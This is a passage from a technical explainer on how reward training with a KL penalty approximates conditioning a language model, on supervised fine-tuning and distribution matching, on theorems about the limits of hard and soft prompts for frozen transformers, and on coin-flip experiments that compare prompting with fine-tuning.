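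A developer who wants to condition on positive reviews can avoid this by turning the score into a pass or a fail. The reward models used in RLHF give graded scores, so β has to stay well above zero, and it is less clear which condition a given score and β represent. Hubinger and colleagues give this as a further reason for a penalty, since the conditions people want from RLHF mostly don't call for maximizing the reward.

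### From prompts to any condition

Jermyn uses the formula to prove that reward training can imitate any prompt. Give each text a reward of λ for every required token that is in its place. If k(x) is the number of tokens that text x gets right, the optimum is

π*(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(λ · k(x)/β)

All texts that contain every required token have the same exponential factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. For a text missing any required token, the factor is at least exp(λ/β) times smaller. As λ grows, the probability of these texts approaches zero, and the distribution approaches the starting distribution conditioned on the required tokens.

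In the model of farmers and soldiers, the first word is "Soldiers" with probability 0.40. Rewarding that word with λ/β = 5 raises its probability to 0.99, but soldiers still fight three times as often as they rest. The same reward works for a "happily ever after" ending, which a left-to-right model cannot take as a prompt.

The same argument extends from prompts to an arbitrary condition c if the reward, instead of counting matching tokens, is λ for a text that satisfies c and 0 otherwise. The optimum then approaches π(x | c) as λ grows. Raising λ has the same effect as lowering β, since only their ratio matters.

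Jermyn's wider claim is that fine-tuning can produce any distribution q within the starting model's support. Substituting the reward β · log(q(x)/π(x)) into the formula gives q, with an unlimited penalty for any text that q excludes. But computing this reward requires knowing the ratio q(x)/π(x), which is how much more likely each text should become. When q conditions on a property of single texts, the ratio is the same for every text that has the property, so a program or person that can recognise the property can supply the reward. For an arbitrary q, writing the reward can be as hard as writing down q.

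### The assumptions

The derivation identifies the best distribution but does not show that training finds it. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) says that RLHF conditions the model only in the limit. He distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis, discussed by Hubinger and colleagues, that models trained with RLHF in practice are best understood as conditional models. The mathematics supports the claim about the limit, but the stronger hypothesis needs four further assumptions to hold, at least approximately.

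The derivation requires training to converge. Hubinger and colleagues report that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. A model whose training stops early may have the same KL divergence and average reward as some target π* but a different distribution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also admit that their theory does not explain why average reward in RLHF experiments is roughly a linear function of the square root of the divergence. This would be partly explained if the starting model's rewards followed a bell curve, because the targets for smaller and smaller β would then lie on exactly such a line. But that line relates the end points of many runs, whereas the experiments followed the course of training.

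The model also needs enough capacity to represent the conditional. For some conditions no efficient model can do so, and for others the available architecture may be too simple. Within a restricted set of models, the one with the highest score is still the one with the smallest KL(π′ ‖ π*), but when β is small it can be a poor substitute for the conditional.

Suppose a model of film reviews can keep "good" and "superb" in the ratio 3 to 1 only if it also writes a negative review 1 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2 it scores 0.682, well above the 0.621 of a model that always writes "good". At β = 0.001 it scores about 0.988, below the repetitive model's 0.998, because the penalty is now so weak that writing 1 per cent negative reviews lowers the score more than never writing "superb" does.

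Dymetman computed a case of this kind exactly. The texts were three tokens long with a vocabulary of three, and a text was valid if its first and last tokens matched. The model in training chose each token using only the previous one, so it couldn't directly match the last token to the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97 per cent of its probability to the three texts that repeat one token throughout, whereas the true conditional gives about 49 per cent to the other six valid texts. At β = 0.1, a single text had 97 per cent. Other settings of the same weights would have come much closer to the conditional. A model that used both earlier tokens had enough capacity to match the conditional exactly, but training at a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem substantially, so the failure here was one of convergence.

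The derivation also assumes that the condition doesn't require texts outside the starting model's support. If π(x) is zero, no finite reward makes π*(x) positive. Strictly, this excludes very little, because language models give almost every text some tiny probability. Multiplying a probability by 10⁵⁰ takes a reward advantage of 115β, or 11.5 at β = 0.1. Whether trained models actually produce text that was extremely unlikely beforehand has to be measured.

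Finally, texts that satisfy the condition have to be common enough for the model to produce some during training. Even for a property that only one text in a million has, the formula gives an optimum at which more than 90 per cent of texts have it, using a 0-or-1 reward and β = 0.06. But a run of 200 steps with 512 texts each has only about a one in ten chance of producing even one such text from the starting distribution. Until one appears, every reward is zero and nothing pushes the model towards the property. Jermyn suggests using a prompt to make the property less rare before training begins. That can help, but the target is then a conditional of the prompted distribution, including any distortion the prompt introduces.

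### A separate update for each prompt

The derivation so far treats the model as writing whole texts. In practical reward training, the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model writes only the responses. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accordingly define a separate target for each prompt. For a prompt u and a response y, it is

π*(y | u) ∝ π(y | u) · exp(r(u, y)/β)

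Training changes which responses follow a prompt but not how often the prompt occurs. In the model of farmers and soldiers, suppose the first word is the prompt and the dataset keeps the two words in their original proportions. If training rewards peace and β is close to zero, "rested" follows both words almost every time, but soldiers do not become rarer. This is nearly the same outcome as under a ban on the word "fought".

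Developers usually want this behaviour in a chatbot, since users choose the prompts. But it means that such training differs from the update in Jermyn's proof, which applies to the whole text, so that evidence about the ending can change the beginning.

The same value of β also imposes a condition more strictly on some prompts than on others. At β = 0.2, the target success rate is 97 per cent for a prompt on which the starting model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent for one on which it succeeds one time in a thousand. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90 per cent requires a β of about 0.23 if the starting rate is 10 per cent and 0.45 if it is 50 per cent. He therefore suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it.

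The objective also places no requirement on prompts outside the dataset. Training will usually change the responses to those prompts too, because the same weights produce them, but the formula does not determine how. Jermyn's worry about generalisation arises from this gap, and only experiments can address it.

### Supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples

Supervised fine-tuning can reach the same conditional without a reward. The developer filters the starting model's output to obtain samples from π(x | c) and trains a copy to predict them. Averaged over such samples, the training loss is

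average of −log π′(x) = KL(π(· | c) ‖ π′) + a constant

The constant is the entropy of the conditional, which does not depend on π′, so the loss is smallest when π′ equals π(x | c). In the film review example, 1,000 draws would yield about 150 samples of "good" and 50 of "superb". A model that fits these samples learns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

This works because the samples come from the base model. If people write the examples, as they often do, fine-tuning moves the model towards the distribution of texts those people write, which need not be a conditional of the base model. With few samples, the model may also learn chance features of those samples or memorise them.

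Supervised fine-tuning puts the conditional first in the divergence, whereas reward training puts the model being trained first. With unlimited capacity and data this makes no difference, since both divergences are zero only when the distributions match. Otherwise, they can rank models differently. For example, suppose one model always writes "good", while a second writes negative reviews half the time and keeps the 3 to 1 ratio of "good" to "superb" in the other half. For reward training at β = 0.2, the first model is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.31 against 1.14. For supervised fine-tuning, the second is closer, with a divergence of 0.69, while the first has an infinite divergence because it gives "superb" no probability.

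### Distribution matching

Distribution-matching methods first define the target distribution, then train a model to approximate it. One algorithm, distributional policy gradients, minimises the same divergence as supervised fine-tuning but draws its samples from the model being trained. It weights each sampled text by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the current model.

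For example, suppose a model partway through training writes "good" 90 per cent of the time, "superb" 2 per cent and negative reviews 8 per cent. The weights are 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 for "good", 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 for "superb" and 0 for the rest. The average weight is 1, and subtracting it means the update makes "superb" more likely and everything else less likely. A 0-or-1 reward would be the same for "good" and "superb". *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) borrowed this subtraction step from reinforcement learning. In its tests on topic, sentiment and gender, the step made training more stable and brought the outputs closer to the constraints.

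They also show that distribution matching can express requirements on the output as a whole, such as that half of the generated texts mention women. No score for a single text can express this, because no single text meets or breaks the requirement. A reward with a KL penalty can still produce the required proportion if β, the strength of the penalty, has the right value. If 20 per cent of the starting model's texts mention women, a reward of 1 for mentioning women gives half at β = 0.72. If only 10 per cent do, β has to be 0.46. Distribution matching takes the required proportion as given and derives the weights from it.

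Kim and colleagues used a method from this family to train the copy that wrote texts containing "amazing". A text the model rarely writes can have a very large weight and destabilise training, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap the weights. They also introduce a parameter that gradually changes the divergence from the one used in supervised fine-tuning to the one used in reward training.

They tested this on 200 test problems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof, using a 7-billion-parameter prover. Training with a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty greatly improved the success rate on a single attempt, but the starting model did better when each had 16 attempts per problem. A setting close to the supervised end solved the most problems within 256 attempts, with some loss of single-attempt accuracy. The target in each case was the filtered distribution, so the results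 suggest that the choice of divergence affects how much of that distribution the trained model retains. The evidence comes from one task and one starting model.

Conditional training, which Korbak also covers in his thesis, turns an indirect condition into a direct one. A scorer rates each passage of the pre-training text, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learns to predict the text and markers together, so prompting it with the "good" marker conditions it on text that the scorer would have approved. Of five ways to use such scores during pre-training, this one gave the best results on most of Korbak's measures. The condition still depends on the scorer's judgement, but training has tied it to one token, so a hard prompt is enough to impose it.

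## Proofs about what a prompt can make a frozen model do

Conditional training makes a hard prompt powerful by preparing the model for it. Someone given a model with frozen weights can choose only the prompt. Theorems about how much a prompt can then achieve seem to contradict one another. According to one, the right prompt can make a frozen model compute anything a computer can. According to another, for some tasks every model has at least one set of answers that no prompt can make it give.

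These theorems concern the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer includes a step called attention, which does the following at every position: it scores the tokens so far for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. A prompt can influence later text only through these averages.

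### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, construct a single transformer of fixed size that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a bit, jumps to another instruction depending on the current bit, or halts. Five instructions are enough to flip a bit:

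1. If the bit is 0, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 0.
3. If the bit is 0, go to instruction 5.
4. Write 1.
5. Halt.

The transformer carries out the program one step at a time and writes each step down as text, which lets it reconstruct the state of the tapes. A simple routine then extracts the answer. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs at most on the order of t log t steps of text. Without this written working, a transformer cannot determine whether inputs of arbitrary length contain an odd number of ones.

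Fixed tokens could impose almost any condition on this transformer's output. If someone could write a program that turns random bits into stories without violence, a prompt containing it would make the transformer produce such stories. But the transformer only executes instructions and contains no information about stories, so the prompt would have to supply everything that a language model learns in training.

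### A prompt as an index

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove a similar result for functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another. The functions must be Lipschitz, meaning that any change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They round every number to a grid, which leaves a finite list of functions, and assign each function its own prompt. They then construct a transformer that applies the function assigned to the prompt it is given.

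For example, if the input and output are each two numbers rounded to 0 or ½, there are four possible inputs and four possible outputs. That makes 4⁴ = 256 functions, and a prompt of eight such numbers can specify any one of them. If the input and output are each ten numbers, there are 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ functions, and the prompt needs 10,240 numbers. The transformer must give the right output for every combination of prompt and input, so building it takes most of the work.

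### A task that defeats every prompt

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite result. It considers two different questions of equal length whose correct answers are the same long string of tokens except at the end, where one has "yes" and the other "no". A single prompt must work for both questions, and it succeeds if the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two correct answers is at least 0.55.

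The proof first shows that for any length limit, some strings require a longer prompt, because there are only finitely many prompts within the limit and each can make only a limited number of answers likely. Second, when the prompt and the string are both very long, the question is a tiny part of the model's input. The model's average over all the tokens is then nearly the same for either question, and so is its probability of "yes" as the last token. If that probability is 0.7 after one question, it is close to 0.7 after the other, which leaves at most about 0.3 for "no".

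The theorem is stated for prompts whose length is at most some power of the answer's length, but this argument works for prompts of any length. The argument does require answers of unlimited length. If the questions and a maximum answer length are fixed in advance, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer that produces any chosen set of answers when given a suitable prompt. The prompt is again an index, this time to a table of answers that the transformer has memorised.

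### Why the theorems are compatible

Part of the explanation is that in the positive results, someone designs a transformer so that prompts will work well on it, whereas a user has to take the model as it is, and that model may respond to prompts much less. In the extreme case, a transformer always outputs zero and no prompt has any effect. Wang and colleagues' paper contains both kinds of result, since it also shows that many given single-layer transformers fail on a dataset of just two examples, whatever the prompt.

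This does not fully reconcile the results of Yu and colleagues with those of Qiu and colleagues. A simple program can do the yes-or-no task by printing the string, checking which question it received and printing the last token, so the transformer of Qiu and colleagues can do it. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to that transformer's special construction, but their theorem covers every transformer of the type they define, including specially constructed ones. The two transformers must therefore differ in their components, most importantly in how they turn relevance scores into attention weights.

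Yu and colleagues study transformers that use softmax, as real models do. Softmax makes each token's attention weight proportional to the exponential of its score. The scores in these transformers cannot exceed a limit set by the model's parameters, so no token can outweigh another by more than a fixed factor. Qiu and colleagues use hardmax, which gives all the attention weight to the token with the highest score, however many other tokens there are.

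If scores always lie between −5 and 5, one token can outweigh another by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When one token has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest, it receives 96 per cent of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 2 per cent in a text of a million. Under hardmax it would receive 100 per cent in both.

The transformer of Qiu and colleagues also calculates exactly and can divide a vector by its length, which restores even a tiny difference to full size. The transformers in the negative result lack this normalisation and can magnify a difference only by a fixed factor. Qiu and colleagues also let the model write out its working before a separate routine reads off the answer, whereas Yu and colleagues score the output itself.

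Real models use softmax, like the model in the negative result, but they also normalise their vectors. Even where the theorem's assumptions hold, the length at which it starts to matter depends heavily on the range of scores. If scores could lie between −10 and 10, the favoured token could keep 99.8 per cent of the weight among a million tokens. Yu and colleagues do not estimate this range for any trained model, so their theorem doesn't show that prompts fail at the lengths people use.

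### Short prompts and long answers

The same dilution limits what a short prompt can do over a long answer. Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt's length grows more slowly than some fixed power (below one) of the answer's length, the prompt's average effect on the loss per token shrinks towards zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. A 100-token prompt makes up about half the text at the answer's hundredth token, but only about 1 per cent at its ten-thousandth.

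They conclude that a short prompt does little to help a model with a long task it could not otherwise do. The theorem does not justify a conclusion this strong, because a small average effect can still be decisive. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in French and raises the probability of a French first word from 0.001 to 0.99. The total loss on a French answer falls by about 6.9, which is less than 0.001 per token if the answer is 10,000 tokens long. Yet the prompt has determined the language of the whole answer, because after a French opening the model would continue in French even without the prompt.

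The theorem compares the model's probabilities with and without the prompt, given the same preceding text, so it leaves out the prompt's influence through what the model has already written. It does apply to an instruction that doesn't affect the answer until near its end, such as a request to change one particular word on the last page.

### Counting prompts and answers

Counting prompts and answers gives a limit that doesn't depend on assumptions about attention. After any prompt and question, at most one answer can have a probability above one half, since the probabilities of all the answers add up to at most one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of up to 10 tokens and about 10⁹⁴ answers of exactly 20 tokens. These prompts can therefore make at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of those answers more likely than not. Lowering the threshold from one half to 1 per cent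 raises that limit only to about one in 10⁴⁵, because at most 100 answers can then reach the threshold for each prompt.

Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any model and any question, prompts can't produce every possible answer when the answers are long enough compared with the prompt. The proof doesn't apply to a prompt as long as the answer, since that prompt can contain the answer for the model to copy.

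However, most of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish. If about ten tokens were plausible at each point, there would be 10²⁰ plausible 20-token answers, and more than enough short prompts to give each one its own. So counting alone can't show that short prompts miss any answer someone might want.

A condition such as "contains no violence" does not require any particular text to be likely. But each prompt produces one distribution, so the number of prompts limits the number of conditions they can impose. Fine-tuning is limited in the same way by the number of possible weight settings.

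Counting bits gives a rough comparison of the capacities of prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 15,600 bits. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 160 million bits, about 10,000 times as many, so a prompt would need about 10 million tokens to match it.

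The prompt can hold at most 470 random ten-digit telephone numbers, which cannot be compressed, and the adapter can hold at most 4.8 million. Many different prompts have nearly the same effect, as do many adapter settings, so neither method is likely to use all of its capacity.

The gap matters most for information the model doesn't already have. A description as short as "no violence" can be enough if the model knows what violence is and treats descriptions as instructions. An adapter's extra capacity is of little use in that case, although the model may still need fine-tuning to follow the description reliably.

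### Very long prompts

More text can also do harm. Yu and colleagues prove that when a prompt is long enough compared with the question and the answer, replacing the question with another of the same length, ending in the same token, hardly changes the probability of a given answer. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If x is the question, y the answer and P the prompt, the change in loss is at most a constant times

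(length of y + 1) · (length of x + length of y) / length of P

The constant depends on the model. For a question and an answer of 50 tokens each, the numerator is 5,100. Even if the constant were 1, the prompt would need 51,000 tokens to lower the bound to 0.1, and the constant could be far larger.

A single prompt in this range cannot make the model answer many questions well. If 90 questions have the same length and last token but different answers, the average loss is at least close to ln 90, the loss of a model that gives each of the 90 answers equal probability whatever the question. Yu and colleagues conclude that "no scaling law exists for hard prompts", in contrast to training, where more data and parameters improve results.

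They also ran a small test with 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. A longer one gave a hint condensed from that problem's solution, and the longest gave all 90 hints. The table lists how many problems each model solved on a single attempt.

| Model | No prompt | Request for a step-by-step proof | Hint for the problem | All 90 hints |
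|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

Adding the other 89 hints made every model do worse than it did with the right hint alone. In one case, a model given equations with logarithms followed a hint for a counting problem. But all four models still did much better with the 90 hints than with no prompt. If their answers had not depended on the question, they would have solved hardly any of the problems. Each hint was about a tenth as long as its solution, so the longest prompt was only about nine times as long as a typical answer. The theorem's formula depends on how the prompt's length compares with roughly the square of the answer's length. The test therefore shows models picking the wrong hint, a milder problem than ignoring the question.

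The result for the short prompt is also hard to interpret. The prompt left the number of solved problems exactly the same for all four models, with either one attempt or ten, which is surprising if the answers were sampled at random. Yu and colleagues report that it did move the first mistake later in the answer, as they expected. The gain from a single hint is weak evidence about the ideal length of a prompt, because the hint revealed part of the solution.

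Their practical advice is to keep the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. They prove that proportional prompts can avoid both dilution and domination, but only by constructing particular transformers, so the advice has to be tested on any given model.

### Finding the right prompt

Even when a good prompt exists, finding it can be hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt up to a certain length brings a given model's loss on a set of examples below a given level is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, but a proposed prompt can be checked quickly by running the model with it.

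The proof turns a logical formula into a transformer and a single example. The vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause, such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃". A prompt represents an assignment by repeating the tokens of the true variables and omitting the rest. The attention step averages over the text, which computes what fraction of it each variable's token makes up. The required answer is the list of clause tokens in order, and the model makes each one likely only if the assignment satisfies that clause. A prompt that makes the whole answer likely therefore gives a satisfying assignment. Assignments that make every variable true or every variable false need a separate, quick check.

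Unless P = NP, this rules out a fast method that always finds the best prompt, but not methods that usually find a good one. Yu and colleagues point out that their result does not cover the searches people run in practice, most of which follow gradients to a prompt that is better than its near neighbours. The result does not favour fine-tuning either, because finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general. For both prompting and fine-tuning, people rely on approximate methods that work on the problems they have.

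A search can also find a prompt that suits the examples by luck and does worse on new ones. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the prompt at most L, Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the success rate on N random examples differs from the true rate by at most

(√(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ))) / √N

The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, prompts of up to 20 tokens and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 183,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most ten percentage points. A more direct calculation, which applies a standard inequality to each possible prompt and adds up the chances of error, requires only about 11,000. For a single prompt that someone wrote without looking at the examples, about 185 are enough. Searching over prompts requires more examples because the more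 prompts one tries, the more likely one of them is to do well by chance.

Yu and colleagues also construct a worst case, a transformer for which a prompt tuned on too few examples fails completely. For every possible sample of N examples, this transformer has a different prompt that produces correct answers on that sample and nowhere else. With 100 examples, a prompt of 40 tokens is long enough to score 100 per cent on the sample and below 10 per cent overall. Such a transformer is very unlike a language model prompted in ordinary English, so a prompt tuned on fewer examples than the formula requires may still work well.

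Fine-tuning has much weaker guarantees of this kind. For the adapter with 160 million bits, the direct calculation would require about 5.5 billion examples, yet a few thousand are often enough in practice. These bounds also assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. None of these theorems addresses Jermyn's worry about what a model does in other situations.

### Soft prompts

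Soft prompts are the main objection to the view that prompting is much weaker than fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues report that Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant showed in 2021 that training a simple prompt can be comparable to tuning all the parameters. The model's original weights stay frozen.

Jermyn's reply that soft prompts are closer to fine-tuning fits how they are made. Developers adjust the vectors by gradient descent on examples, as they would adjust weights. Soft prompts can also hold far more information than text. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, 100 trained vectors hold up to 6.6 million bits, while 100 ordinary tokens hold about 1,560 bits. The success of soft prompts shows that a small trained input can redirect a large model, but not that there is a text prompt with the same effect.

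Even a soft prompt cannot change how a token in the first layer divides its attention among the other tokens of the input. Suppose the last token of a review gives weight 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to "good". If a prompt takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.4 and 0.1, still in the ratio 4 to 1. The prompt has only weakened the input's contribution and added its own.

Wang and colleagues use this to construct two examples that no prompt of any length can make a single-layer transformer fit. Both inputs end in the same token, so the prompt's contribution at that position points in the same direction in both. Suppose the inputs' own contributions point only up or down. If the correct output requires a push to the right for one example and to the left for the other, no prompt can provide both. Fine-tuning can fit both examples, because the part of the layer after attention can learn a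 different output for each attention result. The proof makes some mild assumptions about the weights. It also applies to hard prompts, since every hard prompt is a possible soft prompt.

They tested the prediction on three datasets of this kind, with vectors of ten numbers. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding more trained vectors no longer reduced the error. Fine-tuning the part of the layer after attention reduced the error almost to zero, as did low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common adapter that adds a small trained correction to the weights.

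A prompt's length also limits what it can make a model memorize. Wang and colleagues prove that for any single-layer transformer, there are datasets of n examples that a prompt can fit only if it has at least n vectors. If each vector has d entries, the prompt has at least n · d trained parameters. LoRA can fit n examples with a number of parameters that is also proportional to n · d. This number is sufficient for LoRA but only a minimum for prompts, so prompts may need more parameters than LoRA, but the proof does not establish that they do. Wang and colleagues therefore offer it as only a partial explanation of why prompt tuning often does worse than LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

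For transformers with many layers, they prove a limit only under restrictive conditions. In each layer, the attention step and the step after it each add a correction to the vectors they receive. If the corrections for two different inputs always differ by less than the inputs do, they cannot cancel the difference, so the transformer never gives two different inputs the same output vectors. A prompt of limited size then cannot fit a dataset that requires identical output vectors for different inputs. But a language model can choose the same word after two inputs without producing identical vectors, so the result does not rule out a prompt that makes a model answer "yes" to many different questions.

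The limit on redirecting attention is also weaker in deep models. A prompt changes the vectors that leave the first layer, and the next layer computes its relevance scores from them, so the 4-to-1 ratio need not hold there. Large models have dozens of layers where this can happen, so the success of soft prompts doesn't contradict the single-layer proofs. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their two-example construction extends to several layers.

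## Experiments where the correct distribution is known

A proof can show what some transformer could do with a prompt, but not what a network trained on data will do with one. This is easiest to test on data simple enough that the correct predictions can be calculated exactly. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, adapted them to new coins by prompting and by fine-tuning, and compared the results with the correct predictions.

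### A model as a mixture of tasks

In this account, a task is any process that generates sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias. Each training sequence comes from a task picked at random, and nothing tells the model which task it was. The best the model can do is average the predictions of all the tasks, giving each a share that depends on the text so far:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, task) · P(task | text so far)

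The correct distribution is an average of the distributions for all the tasks, called a Bayesian mixture. By Bayes' rule, each task's weight is proportional to how common the task was in training multiplied by the probability that it would have produced the text so far. Pre-training pushes a network towards this mixture because the average prediction loss is lowest exactly when the network's predictions match it. The network reaches it only if it has enough capacity and training converges.

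Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 and half from one with probability 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 6 heads and 4 tails, the odds are 4² = 16 to 1, so the probability that the next flip is heads is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.765.

Now suppose the training coins could have any bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The mixture then follows Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads as

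(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After the same ten flips this is 7/12, or 0.583. Each prediction is correct for a model with that training data.

A prompt is the beginning of the text. It can change each task's share, but it can't add a task or alter what a task predicts. On this account, the change in shares explains in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from information in the prompt while its weights stay the same.

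### What a prompt can do to the mixture

If the target is a single task that occurred in training, a long enough prompt can raise its posterior probability almost to one. After a prompt with 40 heads in 200 flips, a model trained on coins of every bias predicts heads on the next flip with probability 41/202, or 0.203. One more head raises the prediction only to 0.207, so the model behaves much like a coin of bias 0.2.

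No prompt of six flips gives a predicted probability of heads of exactly 0.2. The closest are 0.25, with one head, and 0.125, with none. A prompt of three tails does give 0.2, but if the next flip is a head, the prediction rises to 0.33. For a coin whose bias is known, the prediction should stay the same whatever flips follow, so the prompt must also keep it at 0.2.

Genewein and colleagues describe two kinds of target that prompts generally cannot reach. One is a chosen mixture of tasks, such as an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. After any prompt made of flips, the weight on a bias θ is proportional to θ^heads · (1 − θ)^tails, which has a single peak, whereas the target has two. A longer prompt only makes that peak narrower. The table shows the predicted probability of heads under the target and under Laplace's rule with different prompts.

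| Flips after the prompt | Two-coin target | No prompt | Prompt of 3 heads, 3 tails | Prompt of 1 head, 5 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 head | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.765 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.556 |

With a balanced prompt, the model's initial prediction is right, but it then updates too slowly toward either coin. A lopsided prompt suits one coin but skews the model's predictions for the other.

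An indirect condition can approximate this target. Filtering long training sequences to keep only those with about 20 or 80 per cent heads would leave roughly the two-coin distribution, but no fixed opening has the same effect.

The other unreachable target is a substantially new task, such as predicting a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 100 alternating flips, Laplace's rule still gives heads a probability of 51/102, or one half, because the order of the flips doesn't matter in any of the training tasks. A coin with an unfamiliar bias is not a substantially new task for a model trained on coins of every bias.

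The limit on mixtures has exceptions, which Genewein and colleagues regard as somewhat artificial. If a model is trained only on flips of two equally common coins, with biases 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves the two coins equally likely. A prompt can also make a mixture more even when one coin dominated it at first. If 1 per cent of training sequences come from a coin that always lands tails and the rest from a fair coin, seven tails in a row raise the probability of the always-tails coin to 56 per cent.

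A more powerful exception occurs when the opening tokens in the training tasks serve as a program for computing a mixture. A prompt can then select any mixture that a program can describe, much as a prompt could program the transformer that Qiu and colleagues constructed. Genewein and colleagues also consider an ideal predictor that mixes all computable processes. Prompts can bring its predictions as close as desired to any computable distribution, but they may have to be very long, and it is an open question whether short prompts would be enough.

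### The coin experiments

The team used a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and has a fixed-size memory. They trained both on sequences of 100 flips from coins of random bias. The targets were a single coin of bias 0.2 and an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. They trained each adaptation method on sequences of 50 flips from the target and tested it on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips. They ran every method ten times.

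Four methods tuned a prompt of six positions and left the network's weights alone:

- an exhaustive search over all 64 sequences of six flips
- a blend of heads and tails at each position, with proportions that add up to one
- any two numbers at each position, in place of the pair that encodes heads or tails
- soft prompting, with a trained vector of 128 numbers at each position, inserted after the layer that turns tokens into vectors

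Five methods changed weights by tuning the layer that turns tokens into vectors, the layer that turns the final vectors into predictions, both layers, all the weights, or a LoRA adapter, which was an option only for the transformer.

The measure was regret, a predictor's total loss minus that of an observer who knows which coin is in use. For the single coin, the best possible regret is zero. Laplace's rule has an average regret of about 2.2 over 200 flips without a prompt and about 1.2 after the best six-flip prompt, so a short hard prompt removes only about half of it.

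Soft prompting was the only prompt method that reached the optimum for the single coin, and it did so on both networks. Performance fell only slightly between the 50th flip and the 200th. Soft prompting's trained vectors put the networks into internal states that no sequence of flips produces, so six vectors can carry more information about the coin than six flips can. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well.

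No prompt method reached the optimum for the two-coin mixture on either network, though soft prompting came closest. The team repeated the soft methods with 25 positions and found only marginal gains. At that length, a search over flips would have to try 33.6 million sequences. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum on both networks. LoRA also reached it on the transformer, as did two of the three ways of tuning the outer layers on the LSTM. The fine-tuned networks stayed at the optimum beyond the 50 flips they had trained on.

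This is the clearest demonstration that fine-tuning can produce a distribution that prompting cannot. The fine-tuning was supervised, on up to 256,000 samples from the target, so the result does not show that reward training would find the same distribution. The failure of soft prompts is also an experimental finding, because the argument about a single peak applies only to prompts made of flips.

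Soft prompts can also use a transformer's built-in computations directly, without selecting anything it has learned, so the mixture account does not explain all of their effects. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts on transformers with random weights, which had never seen a coin flip and so contained no mixture to adjust. Six trained vectors brought such a transformer's predictions close to the optimum, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of random bias, although the predictions quickly got worse after the 50th flip. Longer soft prompts helped little. Soft prompting had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, though the soft prompt's training may not have finished. LoRA worked very well on the untrained transformer.

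### Random integers and missing sentences

In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a much larger network, a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J already trained to follow instructions. They wrote in the prompt that a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 would follow. The model's answers had a KL divergence of 3.37 from uniform, about what it would be if the model picked evenly among only three or four of the 101 numbers.

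Reward training with PPO, a standard algorithm, taught the model to write valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. Every valid number earned the same reward, so, as with the positive film reviews, the reward did not favor changing their proportions. Conditioning on "a valid number" should preserve this skew rather than produce a uniform distribution.

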